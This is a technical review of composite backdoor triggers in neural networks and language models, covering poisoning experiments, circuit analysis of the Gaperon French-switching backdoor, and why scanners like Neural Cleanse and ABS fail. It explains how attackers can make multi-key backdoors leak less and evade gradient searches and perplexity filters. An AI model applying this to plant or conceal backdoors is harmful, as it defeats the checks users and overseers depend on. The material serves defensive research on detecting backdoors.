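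The most revealing test repeated the first key and left out the second. When the keys were names, this activated the backdoor at most 0.3% of the time, so the model did require two different names. The rate was between 19% and 74% with rare strings, and between 6% and 76% with optimised strings. Some of these models had learned a rule closer to "two strange strings" than to the specific pair. The ordinary tests with one key did not reveal this. In Mistral-7B, they activated the backdoor at most 5.2% of the time with rare strings.

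The turn number can also be part of a trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four models to give a fixed reply when the conversation had reached the ninth turn and the user's message contained "cf". The success rate was between 95.6% and 98.7%, and at least 99.98% of the replies that should have stayed normal did.

Lu and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two keys, but this last figure combines the results for three of them. Even so, the backdoor can rarely have fired on one key alone. If only a tenth of those replies had involved "cf" before the ninth turn, and all the mistakes had been among them, the false triggered rate for that combination would be 0.2%.

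Turn number seems to be a much more precise trigger than length. Chat software marks the start of each message with special labels, so the model can count turns without relying on gradual changes in distance. When turn number was the only trigger, one model's backdoor activated at the ninth turn in at least 96.9% of conversations, whether they contained about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. At the eighth turn of conversations with about 3,800 tokens, the model behaved normally 99.8% of the time.

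Lu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can do more than supply poisoned data and has altered the code that calculates the training loss. When the trigger is incomplete, the altered code rewards normal replies and penalises the model for giving the attacker's reply a high probability. This penalty can reduce leakage even when the model's most likely reply is already correct. An attacker who can only add training examples cannot apply it directly.

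### Composite triggers in the BackdoorLLM benchmark

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, compared several attacks on the same models and tasks, including the composite attack of Huang and colleagues. These are averages over three LLaMA models and Mistral-7B:

| Attacker's goal | Single word | Composite trigger | Composite attack, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong sentiment label | 100% | 98.8% | 56.9% |
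| positive or negative slant in a reply | 79.3% | 80.9% | 2.1% |
| refusal of a harmless request | 92.4% | 85.4% | 0.3% |
| answer to a harmful request | 88.9% | 88.0% | 29.9% |

Requiring two words lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, except when the goal was to make the model refuse. The backdoor accounts for little of the high rates without a trigger in the first and last rows. Clean models also gave the attacker's sentiment label 52 to 59% of the time, and some of them often answered harmful requests. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. For slanted replies, the composite trigger succeeded 63% of the time in LLaMA-2-7B and 91% in LLaMA-3-8B.

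Li and colleagues tested prompts with and without the trigger but report no results for prompts with only one of the trigger's two words, so their scores do not show whether the models required both. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports that triggers succeeded more than 94% of the time and that longer ones worked better, but its tests included no deliberate partial triggers.

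## Where a language model combines the parts of a trigger

Success rates and false triggered rates measure only a model's outputs, so to find where a language model combines the parts of a trigger, researchers have to trace the signal through its layers. They have done this most thoroughly for Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor for research. When an English text contains a certain phrase of three Latin words, the models continue it in French.

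*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They were trained on two to four trillion tokens of text, including 25,600 passages, each appearing once, that switched from English to French after a three-word trigger. On 1,000 new documents, the trigger switched the language 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. A second three-word phrase, which switches the output to German, worked almost as well. Godey and colleagues mention no negative samples with only one or two of the words, so the added passages are as consistent with a rule that requires one word as with a rule that requires all three.

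### Activation patching

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, mapped the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Each layer has an attention part, with 32 units called heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the only position that can receive information from the whole prompt.

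To find out which components matter, they used activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the prompt is an English text followed by the trigger. The model prefers French, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, random noise replaces the trigger's tokens, and the model usually prefers English.
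3. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, but with one activation from the clean run in place of its own.

Kulumba and colleagues measured the model's preference as a logit difference (LD), the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The share of the preference that one activation restores is

recovery = 100% × (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt).

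The median logit difference was about 5.5 in clean runs and −0.9 in corrupt runs. If one activation raised it from −0.9 to 2.3, the recovery would be 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

Researchers can also copy an activation in the opposite direction, from the corrupt run into the clean one. If the preference for French then disappears, it depended on the original activation.

When a model computes an AND, restoring activations in a corrupt run can give different results from corrupting them in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that computes "A and B". In the corrupt run, restoring either A or B alone has no effect because the other is still missing, while restoring C brings the output back. In the clean run, corrupting either A or B is enough to change the output. A component that recovers little of the output when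 restored may therefore still be necessary.

### From Latin words to French output

Information about the trigger must first reach the last position. Kulumba and colleagues restored the clean residual stream at that position, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve that rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, so they conclude that this information arrives between layers 3 and 7.

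Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by comparing the real trigger with made-up Latin phrases. In the same model, information about the trigger settled at the phrase's last token within the first eighth of the layers. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this took four to seven layers.

The exact starting point depends on how the researchers corrupt the trigger. At layer 3, recovery was 1% when Kulumba and colleagues used random noise, but 47% when they replaced the trigger with common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the results of the two methods differed by no more than about three percentage points. Noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so the English words are probably the better comparison.

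They also restored the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. They concluded that the computation is spread over about ten heads. That may be right, but the inputs to an AND would also have low recoveries, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. Corrupting one head at a time in a clean run would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results for these heads cover only restoration.

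The model splits each of the three Latin words into three tokens. In the early layers, the last position attends mainly to the final four tokens, which are the end of the second word and all of the third. The attention weights don't show whether information about the first word arrives indirectly, through the end of the second, or contributes little.

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last position, but it doesn't look like French. Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to tell French from English. The probes identified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. For triggered prompts, the probes' estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer.

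The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their measurements give little support for this, because after layer 5 that direction varies from one sentence pair to another. Alternatively, the probes may partly detect the language of the preceding text. In the training sentences, the preceding text and the next word are always in the same language, but a triggered prompt is English text followed by a French word. In either case, a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of French would miss this trigger.

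The last feed-forward layer then converts the signal into higher logits for French tokens. Restoring this layer's output alone recovered 62% of the preference for French. Attention in layer 17 made the next largest contribution, 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and the researchers could not establish what the attention does.

Corrupting the last position at any tested layer removed about 95% of the preference for French when the corruption used English words, and more than 100% when it used noise. At the final layer this is unavoidable, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The results from earlier layers are more informative, because later attention heads could have fetched the trigger again from its original tokens. But the last position also carries information the model needs to continue the text normally, so corrupting it can produce nonsense.

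### Changing the order of the words

Kulumba and colleagues tested all six orders of the three words, A, B and C, while keeping the tokens within each word in order:

| Order of the words | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

When they shuffled all nine tokens instead, the median logit difference was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger. The backdoor still activated occasionally, with the model preferring French on 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of prompts with the original trigger.

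They interpret this as a two-step process. The early heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add a signal for each word to the residual stream at the last position. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the words can appear in almost any order "as long as all three are present".

The last part doesn't follow from addition. Suppose each word adds the same amount to the logit difference. The full trigger raises it from −0.7 to 5.5, so each word adds about 2.1:

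| Words present | Logit difference with addition only | Logit difference with a threshold between two and three words |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| one | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| two | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| three | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A positive value means the model favors French, so if the words' effects were only added together, a single word would activate the backdoor. To require all three words, a later step must apply a threshold that only the three-word total exceeds, as the AND neuron does with its bias. The last feed-forward layer could do this, since it converts most of the signal into French and its output isn't proportional to its input. The threshold could also be in an earlier layer. Finding it would require measuring each layer's response to one, two and three words.

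### The missing tests with one or two words

The shuffled prompts don't provide that measurement. If each word is a key, a shuffled prompt usually contains no keys, because a random order of nine tokens keeps at least one of the three words intact only about 4% of the time. The experiments therefore compare prompts that contain all the keys with prompts that usually contain none, and leave out partial triggers.

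The order tests give some indirect evidence that the model responds to more than one word. If it responded to only one, the order of the other two would make no difference. The reversed phrase, C B A, works only 69.8% of the time, but each of its words is in the same position as in a phrase that works more often. A is also last in B C A and C is also first in C A B, both of which work 96.4% of the time, and B is also in the middle of the original phrase. The position of a single word can't explain the fall, so at least two words must affect the result. This doesn't show that the model needs two words, or all three.

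Other tests on these models don't settle the question either. Godey and colleagues report results only for complete triggers. Lasnier and colleagues use made-up phrases that match the real trigger in length and tokens per word, but they use them as prompts without a trigger, not as partial triggers.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Members of this team supplied the poisoned data for Gaperon, and their own experiments also used a trigger of three Latin words. One of their models, fine-tuned to answer harmful requests after the trigger, behaved normally on 93% of "similar-looking but distinct" triggers, but the team doesn't say whether any of these contained words from the real trigger.

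Ordinary training text may have trained Gaperon not to respond to some of the trigger words on their own. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". "Magnificat" is also the name of a well-known hymn, so it very probably appears in English passages that continue in English. Those passages would act as natural negative samples for that word, but not for combinations such as "Nocturnus Aurorum".

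A backdoor can be very sensitive to token order without requiring the whole trigger. *BadEngram* (2026) reports an example in a model with a different architecture that includes a memory table. The full trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens alone succeeded 79.75% of the time, but reversing or shuffling the full trigger's tokens reduced the success rate to about 0.1%.

### Heads shared with ordinary French

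Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary changes of language. To rank the heads, they copied each head's average output from one set of prompts into another and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct next token in the target language. For the trigger ranking, they copied from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with a made-up one. For the ordinary-language ranking, they copied from prompts in French or German into prompts in English.

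They then compared the top ten heads in each ranking using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, so the lists shared five and six of their ten heads, respectively. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Across all three model sizes, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43.

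The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, as for French and German, so the overlap can't simply be a side effect of planting the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor takes over existing language components instead of building its own.

This applies more to the backdoor's output than to how it combines the trigger words. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads for French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30, long after the model has gathered the trigger words. Disabling the shared heads had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, although it made German text harder for them to predict. The overlap therefore doesn't identify a small set of heads that the French backdoor needs. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models learned several ways of producing French because they saw so much of it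 in training.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

To look for smaller components of the signal, the same research group, Antoun and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs of Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each of these directions, or features, corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

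They first looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or other training text. They scored each feature with F1, where 1 is a perfect detector. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts.

They then tested whether the best candidates controlled the output. In one test, they removed the features from triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched language. In the other, they added a feature to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched. These are the best results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model:

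| Trigger | Where the feature was | Best F1 | Drop in switching after removal (percentage points) | Switching without a trigger after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2 | 2% |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 89% |
| German | attention output | 1.00 | 1 | 0% |
| German | feed-forward output | 1.00 | 4 | 0% |
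| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 92 | 0% |

All three locations had features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much control over the output. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders. In the best single autoencoder for French, the top feature had an F1 of 0.999, and removing the selected features reduced switching from 82% to 3%.

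A feature can detect the trigger without controlling the output if it is a side effect of the computation, or if other components carry the same information. Control can also work in only one direction. In the German results, removing the features stopped the switch to German, but adding one to an ordinary prompt never produced it. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to how little German was in the training data (less than 1%).

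In the best French autoencoder, the top detector for the French trigger is also the top detector for the German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The two phrases share no words, so this feature can't represent a particular Latin word. It seems to represent something more general, such as the presence of a language trigger, which suggests that by layer 15 the model has already combined at least some of the information from the separate words. Whether the feature also responds to only one or two of the words is unknown.

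The triggers were unusually easy to find in this experiment because they appeared in about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders. In the ordinary mixture, they made up about 0.02%. With that mixture, the best F1 for French at layer 15 was still 0.95, but removing the features reduced switching by at most 38 percentage points.

Features after the last layer were less useful. The best French feature had an F1 of only 0.32. Removing it and the other candidates did not reduce switching, which went from 71% to 77%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. By then, the last feed-forward layer has already turned the signal into ordinary French output, so these features mainly reflect that output.

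### Earlier evidence from small models

In an older study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) attributed a larger role to early feed-forward layers. They fine-tuned a 24-layer, 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to produce toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase, then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over prompts without the trigger.

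The backdoor's success rate was 0.29 before any replacement. Replacing the feed-forward part of the second, third, fourth or sixth layer reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention part of any layer from the second to the eighth left it between 0.23 and 0.29. Replacing components after the eighth layer had little effect. In a much smaller model with three layers, replacing any one feed-forward part removed the backdoor completely.

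These results don't directly contradict the Gaperon circuit. The smallest model had a single trigger word, so it had nothing to combine. The larger model's backdoor was weak, and the model learned it in a short round of fine-tuning instead of during pretraining. Lamparth and Reuel also used a different method, removing components from triggered runs, while the main Gaperon figures come from restoring components in corrupted runs. Early feed-forward layers in Gaperon might still help recognise the individual words, because Kulumba and colleagues rule out a positive contribution only for layers 5 to 30.

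### From a fixed phrase to separate keys

The Gaperon trigger is an imperfect substitute for a composite trigger with separate keys. Its three words are adjacent, and its training data apparently included no negative samples, unlike the data Huang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used for their attacks.

Kulumba and colleagues also always put the phrase at the end of the prompt, so its words came together at the same position from which the model predicts the next token. With separate keys, the two positions could differ. The model might combine the keys as soon as the second one appears and pass on a single signal, or it might carry information about each key to the end of the prompt and combine it there.

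Some of the Gaperon results should still apply. Attention, or a similar mechanism, must bring information about the keys together, because feed-forward layers can't move information between positions. The attacker's output probably relies on abilities the model already has, at least when it is something ordinary such as French. The layer numbers and the division of work between heads are much less likely to apply.

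Activation patching could locate the gate in a two-key backdoor. Researchers could run the model on a prompt that contains only key A and copy in activations from a prompt that contains only key B, at B's position. Neither prompt contains the full trigger, so if the attacker's output appears, the model must have combined the keys after the layer where the copy was made. Researchers could then repeat the test at later layers. The layer where the copied activations stop producing the attacker's output would show roughly where the gate is.

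No one appears to have published a circuit study of this kind. Wen and colleagues' backdoor would be a good subject because its training data covers all four combinations of the two trigger features being present or absent. However, length is harder to patch than a word because it has no single position in the prompt.

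## Why searches for one small trigger miss combinations

Someone who receives a trained network usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. A scanner looks for both by examining the network itself. Lin and colleagues ran two leading scanners of the time, Neural Cleanse and ABS (both from 2019), on some of their composite backdoors, and neither detected any. Both scanners search for a single trigger that works on almost any input.

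### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign requires changing many pixels in each picture. If the network has a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works on every picture is no larger than the trigger.

Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest patch that sends images to it. A patch consists of a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it), and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. The patched image is

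x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The search adjusts the mask and the pattern by gradient descent to minimise

classification loss for the chosen label + λ × (sum of the mask values)

over a set of clean images. The loss falls as more images receive the chosen label, and the other term penalises large masks. The program changes λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

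This trigger inversion gives one mask size per label. The scanner then checks whether any label has an unusually small mask:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. If the median size is 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a label with a 16-pixel mask has an index of 44/14.8, or about 3. Neural Cleanse flags a label when its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

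Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with triggers that covered about 1% or 7% of the image. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The recovered patch did not always match the attacker's. In one face-recognition network, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a mask size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. The search only has to find some small pattern that activates the backdoor, so a scanner could in principle detect a composite backdoor without reconstructing its keys.

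### ABS

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, examine individual neurons. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, and the scan has five steps:

1. Run a clean image through the network and record every neuron's activation.
2. Vary the activation of one neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values, and compute the logits.
3. Repeat this with images of different classes, and look for neurons that raise the same label far above the others every time.
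4. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, search for a small image pattern that strongly activates it and leaves the rest of its layer almost unchanged.
5. Add the pattern to clean images and measure how often the network gives the suspected target label.

The last step measures the success rate of the recovered trigger, and a rate near 1 indicates a backdoor. The last two steps are necessary because a neuron that detects an ordinary feature can also raise the score of one label. Such a neuron is usually difficult to activate without changing others in the same layer.

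The recovered triggers succeeded at least 77% of the time on 177 backdoored networks, and usually 100%. The highest success rate among 144 clean networks was 80%. One pattern recovered from a clean network resembled antlers, which are common in CIFAR-10's pictures of deer. Adding antlers to other pictures can make the network answer "deer".

Liu and colleagues designed ABS on the assumption that each target label has one trigger, that this trigger works on images of any class, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal it. They explicitly exclude attacks that require combinations of triggers, so ABS was not designed to detect composite backdoors.

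### Results on composite backdoors

Lin and colleagues compared clean and backdoored networks for the same tasks:

| Scanner and task | Clean network | Network with a composite backdoor | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 objects | 1.37 | 1.26 | index above 2 |
| Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | 1.57 | 1.60 | index above 2 |
| Neural Cleanse, 1,283 faces | timed out | timed out | index above 2 |
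| ABS, CIFAR-10 objects | 0.24 | 0.22 | success rate near 1 |

They conclude that neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS can detect any of their backdoors, which is much broader than what they tested. They attacked seven tasks but have Neural Cleanse results for only two and ABS results for only one, because the available version of ABS ran only on CIFAR-10.

ABS did work on other networks for that task. It detected the backdoor in the network trained without mixed samples, recovering a trigger that succeeded 100% of the time. But it missed three more composite backdoors, which Lin and colleagues made by retraining only some layers of a clean network. The triggers it recovered for these succeeded 24 to 36% of the time. All the ABS tests used the same pair of keys, an airplane and a car.

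The Neural Cleanse figures are averages of ten runs because each search starts from random values, which can strongly affect the result. On one network with an ordinary patch backdoor, Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the real trigger in 60% of runs and something like an airplane's wing in the other 40%. Some individual runs could therefore have flagged a network even when its average index was below 2.

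The face result is no evidence that a composite trigger is harder to detect, since the scan of the clean network also failed to finish within four days. On a smaller network with the same number of people, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Their faster version, which stops most searches early and continues with the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones, took 1.3 hours. Lin and colleagues used a larger network and searched its labels one by one.

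### A trigger as large as an ordinary feature

Neural Cleanse may miss a composite trigger because the trigger is too large to stand out. Lin and colleagues tracked the smallest trigger Neural Cleanse had found as its search progressed. The size soon became exceptionally small for a patch backdoor, but for a composite backdoor it stayed close to the size for a clean network. They saw the same pattern in ten other networks.

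This is good evidence that the search found no unusually small trigger. It doesn't show that the search found the composite trigger and measured it as large, because the smallest pattern could have been an ordinary feature of birds or of some other class.

The trigger sizes make the explanation plausible. A 4 × 4 sticker needs a mask of only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, while half an airplane and half a car fill the whole image. The search could keep only the most recognisable parts, such as a wing and a wheel, but these would have to activate two detectors and outweigh the object already in the picture.

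Requiring the patch to work on 99% of images may increase its size further. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's own trigger fell well short of that rate, so the search might need a larger mask than one that only reproduces the trigger. The search could also find an exaggerated pattern that works better than real photographs, since trigger inversion optimises the pattern directly.

A single-key backdoor can also escape detection if its trigger is large. In tests on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every patch that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and no larger ones. The limit depends on how much of an image one must change to produce the other labels. For a network that distinguishes 1,283 faces, Wang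 and colleagues could detect patches that covered up to 39% of the image.

The size explanation therefore doesn't depend on the AND condition, and it doesn't apply to every composite trigger. Two 3 × 3 stickers that must appear together cover only 18 pixels, so if Neural Cleanse missed that backdoor, size wouldn't be the reason.

### No single neuron to find

ABS may fail because a composite backdoor doesn't create a neuron that responds strongly to the trigger. Lin and colleagues measured how much the largest activation in each hidden layer rose when they added a trigger. They found a large increase with a patch trigger but no obvious increase with a composite trigger. They attribute this to the composite attack's use of features that the network already had.

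This doesn't fully explain the result, because ABS sets activations directly and doesn't need the keys to be present. Suppose the network had one gate neuron with a large weight to the target label's logit. Stimulating that neuron would raise that logit on every image, so ABS should flag the neuron as suspect.

The scan could still fail in two ways. The network may have no single gate neuron, either because many neurons share the gate or because the AND arises from a comparison of logits. Alternatively, ABS may have identified the gate neuron but failed to construct an image that activates it, since that image would need both trigger features. Lin and colleagues report only the success rate of the recovered triggers, which would be low in either case. A list of the neurons ABS suspected would help distinguish the two cases.

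ABS could also reveal a gate by stimulating the detector for one key. With the gate ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and key B absent, raising x₁ to 3 gives an output of 1.5, three times the output for a normal full trigger. But if x₁ is the airplane detector, this also raises the logit for "airplane". ABS ranks neurons by how much more they raise their top label than the runner-up, so it might rank this one low. Even if it ranked the neuron high, ABS would have to find an image pattern that activates the detector three times as strongly as a normal airplane.

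Liu and colleagues tested ABS against three training methods designed to hide a single-trigger backdoor, including one that made the activations within a layer more alike. ABS still detected the backdoors, even when they were spread over many neurons, once it examined 40 suspected neurons instead of ten. A composite backdoor might be harder to detect, because both the neurons and the keys have to work together. ABS can be extended to stimulate groups of neurons, but the number of possible groups grows quickly.

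### A closed gate gives no gradient

A gradient tells a search how a small change in each pixel would affect the result. A closed gate can leave it with no useful information about the keys. Take the gate ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) from earlier, and start with neither key present:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | Gate's output | Slope for either key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
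| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At (0, 0), a slight increase in x₁ or x₂ leaves the output at zero, so the gradient through the gate is zero. Even when key A is fully present, adding a small part of key B leaves the output at zero. The penalty on the mask also pushes the search to remove any pixels that contribute to either key. Ordinary features of the target label have a nonzero gradient, so the search is likely to find those instead.

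Some clean images already contain a key, which makes the search easier but doesn't solve the problem. On a picture of an airplane, the search starts at (1, 0) and needs to raise x₂ by only 0.5 to open the gate, but the slope is zero until it does.

Smooth activation functions don't necessarily help either. The SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input, has a slope of about −0.04 at an input of −1.5. A search that follows this slope would move slightly away from both keys.

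Liu and colleagues describe similar flat regions in ReLU networks. When they vary one neuron and hold the others fixed, a later neuron's output can stay at zero until the weighted sum of its inputs becomes positive. ABS gets past these regions by sampling a wide range of activations instead of following a slope. It still uses gradient descent in the next step to search for an image pattern.

Lin and colleagues report no gradients for their composite backdoors, so there is no direct evidence that this is why the scanners failed. Leakage could also restore the gradient. Suppose key A has a small effect on the target label by itself, so that the trigger's contribution is

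ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + 0.1x₁.

At (0, 0), the slope for x₁ is now 0.1, so the search can strengthen key A. Once x₁ passes 1.5, the gate opens even without key B. The slope for x₂ then rises from 0 to 1, and the search can either add key B or keep strengthening key A. If the network caps x₁ at 1, the search can add key A but gets no gradient towards key B.

An attacker who uses negative samples to reduce leakage may therefore also make the backdoor harder to find by gradient descent. But a false triggered rate of zero doesn't guarantee a zero gradient, because that rate counts only changes in the network's final answer. In the earlier AND without a gate neuron, one key can leave the answer unchanged even though the slope is positive from the start.

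A zero gradient is the least convincing of the three explanations for the networks of Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues used no negative samples, and their results for mixed images may show some leakage. A better test would use two small stickers, to remove the problem of trigger size, and compare backdoors trained with and without negative samples.

### The cost of testing every pair

A defender could test combinations directly instead of relying on a gradient to find them. A network with n classes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of classes, which is 45 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 822,403 for 1,283 faces. If each pair needs a separate search for every remaining label as the target, the defender has to run 360 searches for CIFAR-10 and about 1.05 billion for the faces.

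Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per search. At that rate, even one search per pair would take about 139 days for the faces. Giving the network pictures of each pair and recording its answers would be faster, and the defender wouldn't have to guess the target in advance. However, each pair would need several pictures to cover differences in pose, size and position. With three keys, there are 120 combinations for CIFAR-10 and more than 351 million for the faces.

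These counts include only keys that are classes of the network, so they leave out keys such as a sticker, a colour or an umbrella's position.

Wang and colleagues suggest a different search for backdoors that work on only one class. For each pair of source class and target label, they look for a small patch that makes the network give the source images the target label. With ten classes, this requires 90 searches. They tested the method on handwritten digits with a single-key backdoor. It might also help with composite triggers, because pictures of airplanes already contain one key and the patch only has to add the other.

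Some later scanners do find composite backdoors. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* proposes a method for complex triggers that distinguishes an injected trigger's features from natural ones.

### Worst-case hardness with a single patch

Finding a trigger can be hard even when it is a single patch in a known position. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied the problem of deciding whether a given set of pixels can be assigned values that make a ReLU network give a target label on every allowed input. Each of these pixels may take only values from a given finite list.

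Even a patch of 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible settings. Checking one of them is also hard, because the patch has to work whatever the rest of the image contains. Problems of the form "is there a patch that works for all inputs?" belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate. Wurm proved that trigger detection is complete for this level, so it is at least as hard as every other problem there.

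The proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem is a list of clauses, each satisfied by certain true-or-false values of its variables. The patch sets some of the variables and the rest of the image sets the others. The network counts the satisfied clauses and gives the target label only if at least one clause fails. A patch is therefore a trigger exactly when no setting of the remaining variables satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such a patch exists is known to be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

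One consequence is that a scanner cannot always give the right answer with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier, a tool that can prove a statement about a network's output on a whole range of inputs. This holds unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely. Wurm notes that Neural Cleanse instead searches heuristically over possible triggers.

Worst-case hardness is therefore not unique to combinations. The pixels in Wurm's problem don't have to be adjacent, so two separate stickers can count as one patch. A scanner might also check that each sticker has no effect alone, but this adds another condition on all inputs and doesn't move the problem to a higher complexity level. The theorem doesn't cover triggers such as a pair of people, who can appear anywhere and look different in every photograph.

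We can also conclude little from the theorem about typical trained networks. Neural Cleanse detected all six backdoors in Wang and colleagues' main tests, even though the general problem is this hard. The failure on composite triggers needs a more specific explanation, such as the triggers' size or a missing gradient.

Neural Cleanse also lets pixel values vary continuously, whereas Wurm's theorem covers a finite list of values. Whether the continuous problem is equally hard is still open. Wurm shows that the two versions can have different answers. In the network from the proof, a value of ½ makes both a statement and its negation count as false, which can create a trigger where none exists with the listed values. Wurm suggests this is one reason scanners sometimes recover triggers that nobody planted. The antlers that ABS found have a simpler explanation, since they are an ordinary feature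 of one class.

### Filters that check each input

Other defences examine each input as it arrives. Huang and colleagues found that three of these performed poorly against their composite backdoors. However, they describe no matching tests on single-key backdoors, so it is unclear how much of the poor performance was due to the second key.

An AND condition should make filtering easier in one respect, because removing either key stops the backdoor. A filter that independently caught each of two keys half the time would stop 75% of triggered prompts.

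ONION removes one word of a prompt at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with film reviews. It flags a word if removing it sharply lowers the prompt's perplexity. In the test, it flagged none of the keys in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the input, so it could have disabled the trigger in at most 12.1% of prompts.

Huang and colleagues explain that an attacker can choose common words and natural positions so that each key changes the perplexity very little. Their measurements give mixed support for this, because on the Emotion dataset perplexity rose only slightly for the prompt as a whole, but not for its separate parts. They also put the words at the end of each part for those measurements, but near the beginning for the ONION test.

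IMBERT uses the model's own gradients or attention scores to find the words that most influence its answer, then masks or removes them. Huang and colleagues tested the attention version on the Emotion dataset, with backdoors trained at 10% poisoning, and the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. They suggest that attention scores are less informative here because the models learned to predict the next word, so the link between input words and the answer is less obvious than in an ordinary text classifier. That explanation would also apply to single-key backdoors, and it doesn't explain how the gradient version would perform.

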